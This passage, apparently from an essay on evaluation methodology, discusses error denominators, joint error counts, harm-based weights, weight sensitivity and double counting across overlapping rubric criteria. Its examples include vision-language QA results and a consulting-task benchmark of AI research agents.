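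When there is no obvious denominator, an evaluator can try several. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) divides the same MQM-style penalty by words, by segments and by characters in the source, then by words again with short pages left out. For all three models tested, the reported gains have the same direction in all four calculations.

### Joint counts

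Even with a clear denominator, separate error rates don't show how often two errors occur in the same output. An evaluator can fix this by publishing joint counts, which give the number of outputs with each combination of errors.

Cheng and colleagues report enough figures to calculate these for a test with questions about images. LLM judges checked whether each answer covered the essential facts and whether it contradicted anything known about the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. Based on those two rates alone, the share of answers passing both checks could be anywhere from 26.5% to 58.8%. The paper also reports the share that passed both, so the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

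| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the facts, no contradiction | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| Covers the facts, but has a contradiction | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| No contradiction, but misses essential facts | 11.9% | 20.6% |
| Both faults | 20.4% | 19.5% |

The two models are close on fully acceptable answers, but GPT-5 more often gives an answer that is incomplete but otherwise sound, while Gemini more often gives one that looks complete but contains a mistake, which a user is less likely to notice. With these four figures, readers can apply a gate or any weights they like. They can also decide how much to deduct from an answer with both faults, which needn't be the sum of the two separate deductions.

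### Weights and harm

To choose between A and B, a user only needs to judge whether $w$, the harm done by added content relative to an invalid record, is above or below 2.7. If a clerk can redo an invalid record in one minute, but an invented award in a printed programme takes half an hour to correct, $w$ is about 30 and A is clearly better. If the records go to an ambulance crew and an unreadable one delays treatment, while most additions are harmless background, B is probably better.

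The Japanese scheme comes closer to this than most, because annotators judge severity by the translation's purpose and the error's likely real-world impact. An error is critical if it makes the translation unusable and may cause injury, financial loss or damage to someone's reputation. But the penalties of 1, 10 and 100 look like round numbers chosen for convenience rather than estimates of harm. Rubric weights need the same scrutiny, since changing them reordered the Lind replies.

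Evaluators who can't estimate harm can at least check whether the weights change the results. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compares five automatic interpreting systems with 26 human outputs for each of four texts. Its main analysis counts a major error as five minor ones, and it repeats the comparison with ratios of 3:1 and 10:1 and with major errors only. On one planned text, system B beat 22 of the 26 human outputs at 3:1 but only 15 when minor errors didn't count. On one of the unplanned texts, it beat three under every weighting. The weights therefore affect system B's exact standing against the human interpreters, but not the finding that it does much better on planned texts than on unplanned ones.

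### One fault counted several times

Even well-chosen weights can go wrong if criteria overlap, because a total then counts one fault several times. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three AI research agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, which were accurate data, sound reasoning, relevance, correct execution (of calculations, for instance) and format. Each report also had to pass about 15 yes/no checks. The basic score gives half the weight to each part:

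$$\text{score} = 0.5V + 0.5 \times 100 \times \frac{\bar{r}}{3}$$

Here $V$ is the percentage of checks passed and $\bar{r}$ is the average of the five ratings.

An expert had cut down the criteria to remove overlap, but pairs of the final five still had an average correlation of about 0.60. The highest was 0.74, between accurate data and correct execution. The average rating correlated at 0.80 with the share of checks passed.

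Suppose a report miscalculates a revenue figure. Both the figure and the calculation are wrong, so a consultant lowers both ratings from 3 to 1, which takes 13.3 points off the score. Lowering only the format rating by the same amount takes off 6.7. The wrong figure may also fail some of the yes/no checks, each worth about 3.3 points. The error may well deserve a larger penalty than bad formatting, but here the size of the penalty depends on how many criteria happen to cover it.

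The correlations don't show how much double counting took place. One consultant gave all five ratings for a report, so halo effects may have contributed. Complete failures also raise the correlations, because they lower every rating at once.

The paper's counts of zero ratings show why this matters. The table gives these counts for each agent, along with its average score under the basic formula and under a stricter version with a gate, which sets a report's whole score to 0 if any of its five ratings is 0.

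| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ratings | 35 | 74 | 62 |
| Reports with at least one zero | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Average zeros in those reports | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Average score, no gate | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Average score, with gate | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |

Gemini had the most zeros, but Claude had more reports with at least one zero. Asthana and colleagues note that o3 had exactly seven zeros on each criterion and interpret this as a "conservative" way of failing. But only seven of its reports had any zeros, so those seven must have failed completely, with a zero on all five criteria. The counts for each criterion don't show this overlap.

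This also explains why the gate affected the agents so differently. It lowered o3's score by less than 0.1 points because o3's failed reports already scored close to zero. It lowered Claude's score by 11.7 points because Claude's reports with a zero often had reasonable ratings on other criteria. The order of the three agents stayed the same, but the gap between o3 and Claude doubled. Under a third rule, which required an average rating of at least 2.5, at least 80% of the checks and no zeros, the agents passed 13–16% of the time and didn't differ significantly.

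Merging the two most closely related criteria would reduce the double counting, but it would also hide the difference between an invented figure and a calculation error. It is better for annotators to record each fault once and list every criterion it affects. The evaluator can then deduct points for the wrong revenue figure once and still report that it affected both the data and the calculation.
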